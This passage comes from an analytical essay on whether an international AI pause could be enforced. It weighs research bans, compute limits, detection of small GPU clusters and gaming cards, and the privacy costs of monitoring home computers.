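Each government would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could track that many, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more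 know the basics.

The draft's best precedent is nuclear secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out independently. But building a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, while someone who learned how to train a dangerous model on 16 H100s could already own the chips legally. Scher and colleagues also cite the US controls that limited the spread of encryption until 1996, a less encouraging example because every web browser now includes strong encryption.

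*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes several ways a research ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments might also keep inspectors out of classified programs, leaving rivals unable to tell whether secret AI research was going on. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

Even so, a leaky ban could slow progress a great deal. Most of the work now happens at companies that hire openly and publish or sell the results, and governments could stop that work fairly easily. If much of the progress comes from better data, a ban would also be easier to enforce, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and spending on that scale is hard to hide. A secret group could generate training data cheaply with an existing open model, but it would have fewer people to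 check the data and less hardware for experiments.

#### AI systems that do research

Interviews with scientists would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. MIRI's draft lets people run existing open models without oversight, so a violator could use the unmonitored allowance to do small-scale research with AI. MIRI therefore wants the halt to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research.

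A violator with a small laboratory might still make slow progress, because it would have to divide the same chips between running the AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the final model. Epoch AI's review predicts that shortages of computing power will hold back automated research even at large companies, but it gives roughly a 15 percent chance of something like a 100,000-fold gain in training efficiency in a single year after AI automates the research. At that rate, the safe limit would fall to the level of a gaming card in less than four months.

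#### Sudden advances

Progress can also come in jumps. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2 (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

Suppose a ban holds ordinary progress in training efficiency to 1.2-fold a year, but a secret group makes one discovery as important as the transformer just after the pause begins. The safe limit falls at once from 16 H100-equivalents to 2.2, and it meets the gaming card after 3.6 years instead of eight. If the discovery makes training 45.7 times as efficient, the limit falls to 0.35, which is already less than one RTX 5090.

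The authorities might not find out in time, because a secret group would not submit its model for testing. The best protection may be that important discoveries are hard to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage was modest in very small training runs, so a group with little hardware might overlook the next such invention. But this may not offer much protection when anyone is allowed to keep 16 H100s, which provide far more computing power than Gundlach and colleagues needed to see the transformer's advantage growing.

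### AI that might need only a gaming PC

These estimates all concern improvements to roughly the present kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, who studies possible AI that learns as the brain does, argued in 2025 that a different kind might need only consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current models, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. They also expect alternatives to deep learning, the approach behind all of today's leading models, to use far less computation. They acknowledge that their proposed agreement would not be robust if such an alternative succeeded.

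The minimum hardware such an AI would need depends partly on how much computation the brain does, which nobody knows. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, twenty years of learning would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in 15 months and an RTX 5090 in 95 years. If the brain does only 10^13 operations per second, the gaming card would need less than a year. Either way, the programmer would also have to reproduce whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, which nobody knows how to do.

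One reply is that language models, perhaps with a few additions, may become dangerous first, so governments should deal with them first. Another is that researchers would need many experiments to find a new kind of AI, even if the finished version could run on one graphics card, and limits on computing power would slow those experiments too. Better language models might also help to discover such an AI, so even someone who doubts that language models could become superintelligent has a reason to cap them.

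But a cap could also intensify the search for other approaches, because companies that can't build larger language models would still have money and talented researchers to put into it. Without a cap, investors might lose interest in the whole field if language models turned out to be a dead end. On the other hand, a cap might discourage investment in every kind of advanced AI, especially if governments made clear that they would extend it to any new approach. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger.

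If Byrnes is right, the choice between eight, 16 and 1,000 unmonitored chips would make little difference once someone found the new method. Governments would have to rely on the research ban, and this is the kind of research they would find hardest to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that a project to develop another kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and "commonly available hardware".

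## Whether small clusters and home computers could be monitored

A limit on hardware does little unless governments can find the people who exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how low an enforceable limit could be. They concluded that investigators could find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody was hiding them, but would have much more trouble finding smaller ones. The allowances of eight and 16 H100s are both less than 1/600 of that size.

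### How small a facility investigators can find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments must keep the owners of monitored chips from misusing them, ensure that newly made chips go to monitored facilities, and find chips that are already outside those facilities. For each task, they collect the methods recommended in eight proposals and ask whether these would still work for smaller facilities.

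Inspectors know where monitored chips are and can cut the power if in doubt. New chips come from so few factories that governments could halt production in the worst case. Monitoring known chips and controlling production both become more expensive as the rules cover more owners, but they can work for clusters of any size. Searching for chips elsewhere fails below a certain size, because a small facility looks like an ordinary building and there are many more of those to check.

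| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide with at least that much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common at hospitals and hotels | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

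A facility with 100 H100s would fit in a 12-meter shipping container and, at one kilowatt per chip, would need about 100 kilowatts. Millions of American businesses use power on that scale, so its electricity bill would not reveal it. Sixteen H100s would need 16 kilowatts, and eight would need about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

The figure of 10,000 depends mostly on one test, in which a program that looks for data centers in satellite images recognized every one above 10 MW and missed every one below. The sample included only four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They leave out legal and political obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's searches. If owners were hiding their chips, even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection.

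Sales data can reveal owners whom satellites would miss, but they don't necessarily show where the chips are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named owners, but public sources had let it locate the facilities holding only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. It attributed 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China, and the other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. About a million chips are likely to stay unaccounted for, enough for about 60,000 clusters of 16.

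The study leaves out consumer graphics cards, which is its most important limitation for home computers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if governments prevented new chips from reaching unmonitored owners, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But if gaming cards remained on general sale, shops would add to the unmonitored stock every day, and governments would have to keep searching.

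### What enforcement at 16 chips would rest on

Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about small clusters. They rate how useful each method of finding chips would be for clusters of different sizes, both for a government searching its own country and for other governments checking the result. The table gives some of their ratings, with "No" meaning that they do not list the method as useful at that size.

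| Method | 10,000 H100s, own government | 16 H100s, own government | 16 H100s, other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales and supply records | Very | Somewhat | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Very |
| Payment or storage for owners who hand over chips | No | Very | Somewhat |
| Monitoring of the black market | No | Very | Very |
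| Satellites and aircraft | Very | No | No |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat | No | No |

The monitoring methods that still work for a cluster of 16 H100s depend on paperwork and people. Scher and colleagues rate none of their methods as useful for a single H100.

Mandatory reporting would reveal most clusters at universities and companies, which have budgets, auditors and a reputation to protect. It would also make the remaining clusters easier to police, since any cluster missing from the register would be illegal and an inspector would not have to prove what its owner was doing with it. But someone already planning a forbidden training run would not report their cluster.

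Authorities could find some of those people through sales records. They would collect several years of records from chipmakers such as NVIDIA and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Two eight-H100 servers together cost about half a million dollars, so the original sale almost certainly left an invoice, though later sales may not have. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

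Whistleblowers matter most for detecting secret government projects, which would need technicians, guards and researchers, any of whom might talk. Two friends running 16 chips in a workshop would have no employees who could report them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less attention, so there is less information for anyone to pass on.

Production tracking has none of these weaknesses, because inspectors can count chips as they leave the factory. If it worked, the number of untracked data-center chips would stop growing and then fall as old ones failed. Production tracking is therefore the strongest part of MIRI's plan, but it would not cover gaming cards unless governments tracked those too.

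The think tank IAPS modelled how well US export controls could stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling gaming cards. It estimated that well-funded buyers could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and that better rules and enforcement would reduce the number by about two-thirds. Treaty inspectors would have more power than export officials, who can't search Chinese warehouses. But their job would be much harder because they would have to find much smaller stockpiles, since 38 RTX 5090s are enough to exceed MIRI's limit.

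A limit of 16 would therefore work somewhat like a tax law, in that most organizations would obey it and the authorities would catch some of the others. This would be a large improvement on no limit if dangerous training required a well-staffed laboratory, but a much smaller one if two determined people could do it.

### When one graphics card is enough

Barnett expects that controlling AI through hardware would become infeasible in the extreme case where someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU. He doesn't say when this might happen, and the timing depends mainly on how quickly training methods improve.

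To enforce a ban in that situation, governments would need to know what individual home computers were doing. They could not learn this from an electricity meter, because an RTX 5090 at full power uses less electricity than a space heater. They would need software or a modified chip inside each computer to detect AI training.

Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 million homes had a powerful enough graphics card and ten owners were training something forbidden. A detector that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only one innocent owner in a thousand would also flag about 50,000 innocent people. Investigators would also have to distinguish the ten from hobbyists training small, legal models on the same cards.

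If monitoring missed even one dangerous model, the failure could be permanent, because the model's owner could copy it, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. A model trained on one gaming card would almost certainly run on one too, so if its creator put it online, millions of people could use it the same day. Governments would then have to control what people ran on their computers as well as what they trained.

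Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He thinks governments could reverse four of them if they became worried enough: tampering with monitoring devices, political influence by AI companies, refusal to allow inspections, and weak enforcement. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new kinds of AI, the creation of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can survive without human help.

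Barnett rates losing track of chips in between, as difficult to reverse. That seems about right for gaming cards. Nobody could collect them all, but they break or become obsolete over a decade or two, so changing what shops sell would eventually change what people own. A published training method doesn't wear out. If governments can't prevent the spread of both hardware and better methods, Barnett's ratings suggest giving priority to limiting the spread of methods.

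### Home computers and liberty

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They don't explain what governments should do if the research ban failed and they had to choose between monitoring home computers and letting people train dangerous AI on them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that restricting AI needlessly would be a much smaller mistake than allowing it to cause extinction. By that reasoning, even very intrusive monitoring would be justified if it slightly reduced the risk of extinction. MIRI's moral objection is therefore hard to reconcile with its view of the stakes, unless the monitoring wouldn't work or would give governments power that was comparably dangerous.

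They do address the wider worry that an AI treaty would help authoritarian governments. They think the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence if somebody managed to build one that obeyed them. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. This is a reasonable defense of inspecting data centers, but it would be a much weaker defense of inspecting homes.

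A lively public argument on the subject followed a July 2026 post by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. Alexander was defending Plan A, a proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project that he had presented in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly slow AI development and gradually raise the permitted level of capability. Chip factories, large buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, a system critics had called a global panopticon.

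Alexander compares the plan to US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and pass inspections, which annoys doctors and patients, but the drug remains cheap and most people never notice the rules. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among US industries to the 95th. The comparison works well for data-center chips. It would be less reassuring if gaming cards became dangerous, because pharmacies must record every patient's purchase of these medicines in a state database.

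He says nobody would need a license for a laptop or phone. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, more than anyone could secretly recruit. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips.

This is a good argument about models at today's frontier, but a poor one if MIRI is right to worry about training at 10^24 FLOP, which about 150 RTX 5090s could complete in a year if they worked together efficiently. The estimate will also become outdated as methods improve. Suppose the world has nine billion phones and computers, and training a certain dangerous model would take 5 percent of them, or 450 million. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, training that model would take about two million devices after five years and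 under 8,000 after ten. Plan A could speed this up, because it would require AI companies to publish the research behind their models. Alexander values this rule because it would prevent a few companies from monopolizing AI, but it would also give violators the most efficient methods available.

Several readers were unconvinced. One worried less about laptops than about home servers built from secondhand data-center parts, which get cheaper every year. This reader could accept limits only on hardware too powerful to run at home, and called any restriction on what could run from a normal 120-volt outlet "much too dystopian".

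The current proposals easily pass that test. An ordinary American circuit can continuously power a PC with one H100 or two RTX 5090s, so the proposed limits of eight and 16 H100s are far more than one outlet could power. But the reader also wanted the limit to rise as technology improved. If chips' speed per watt doubles every two years, as it has for leading AI chips, one outlet will be able to power more than 30 H100-equivalents in ten years, about twice MIRI's limit. Better training methods would meanwhile require a lower limit, so governments could keep satisfying this reader only if they stopped those methods from improving.

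Another reader asked why anyone should care what a few hobbyists hate if humanity's survival is at stake. Someone else replied that Alexander could have called the plan an unfortunate but necessary trade-off, but had instead denied that it was like a surveillance state. That criticism seems fair. Alexander does acknowledge some limits on freedom, including a ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 and a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware. But his reassurances to home users depend on dangerous training continuing to require far more computing power than home computers have.

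### Options once consumer hardware matters

#### Lowering the limit

Governments could reduce the allowance from 16 H100s to about one without making an ordinary gaming PC illegal. University labs and gaming cafés would be most affected. Since Scher and colleagues know of no useful way to find a single H100, a limit near one would mostly restrain people who obey the law anyway.

#### Restricting gaming cards

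Plan A's fallback is to redesign consumer chips so that people can't use them to train AI. This would begin if production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, which Astral Codex Ten expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Readers objected that no chip could handle graphics but not AI, because both consist largely of linear algebra. A chip can still be much slower at AI than at games, as NVIDIA's cards for China are. IAPS recommended that manufacturers make consumer and AI chips more distinct, but warned that precise technical rules are very hard to write because designers find ways around them.

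If a research ban held training efficiency gains to 1.2-fold a year, stopping gaming cards from getting faster would add about 12 years to the time before one card could train something dangerous. Cutting the AI speed of new cards to a quarter of an RTX 5090's would add another seven and a half years. If training efficiency continued to triple each year, the same cut would add only 15 months. These figures exclude the cards people already own. A violator could buy old RTX 5090s as long as they still worked, so governments would have to impose the restriction long before they needed it.

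Some of Alexander's readers would strongly resist. One was more afraid of a chip that restricted what its owner could do than of any registration scheme. Another would rather go back to the hardware of 10 or 20 years ago than use newer chips with some functions disabled. This may be more practical than it sounds, because a slower chip would have no disabled functions for its owner to unlock.

A less intrusive version would let the chip prove that it had not been used for forbidden training and reveal nothing else. One commenter on LessWrong suggested developing such hardware in the decades before home computers become dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features for data-center chips are two to five years away. Replacing the world's home computers would take much longer, but such hardware seems the best way to reconcile privacy with enforcement if the commenter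 is right about having decades.

#### Restricting connections

Limits on how fast cards can exchange data would have little effect on gamers, since most use only one card. They would make it harder to combine many cards, though researchers keep finding ways to train over slow connections. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of such training, but he expects that skilled violators might avoid detection. This would also mean monitoring the connections of millions of households, and neither measure would help when one card is enough for the training.

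#### Reducing production and sales

A tax or a tradable quota could reduce the number of new cards. This makes sense if dangerous training requires a twentieth of the world's computers, as Plan A estimates. But if it requires 150 cards, halving production would raise the price of cards without making 150 of them hard to get.

Governments could also stop sales of powerful hardware to small buyers and offer them remote access instead. Barnett recommends this for AI chips. For gaming cards, it would mean streaming games from monitored data centers. This would keep new cards out of violators' hands more reliably than any of the other hardware measures, but it would also end private ownership of powerful new computers. One of Alexander's readers already saw a trend toward individuals having only enough computing power to connect to the cloud.

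#### Restricting research

A research ban doesn't require home inspections, because it restricts the relatively few people who can advance frontier AI rather than millions of computer owners. Those few would lose a serious amount of freedom, but governments could enforce the ban far more easily than rules about home computers. Without a research ban, most of the hardware measures would also gain little time.

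#### Accepting a shorter pause

The alternative is to plan for a pause that ends before home computers become dangerous. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk but might also be too short to make advanced AI safe.

If only very large training runs are dangerous, a pause of this kind might only require a search for large data centers. If the danger begins at 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the largest runs of 2025, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 32 years to reach it. A cluster of that size is near the smallest that investigators can find. If training efficiency tripled each year, the time needed would fall to two years after about two and a half years of the pause. If a research ban held efficiency gains to 1.2-fold a year, that drop would take 15 years. But if the danger begins at 10^24 FLOP, the same cluster could reach it in a little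 over a day, and a search for large data centers would provide almost no protection.

Governments would have to choose without knowing which of these figures was right. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The less leaders could see of what people did with small clusters and home computers, the harder it would be to judge the risk of a secret project.
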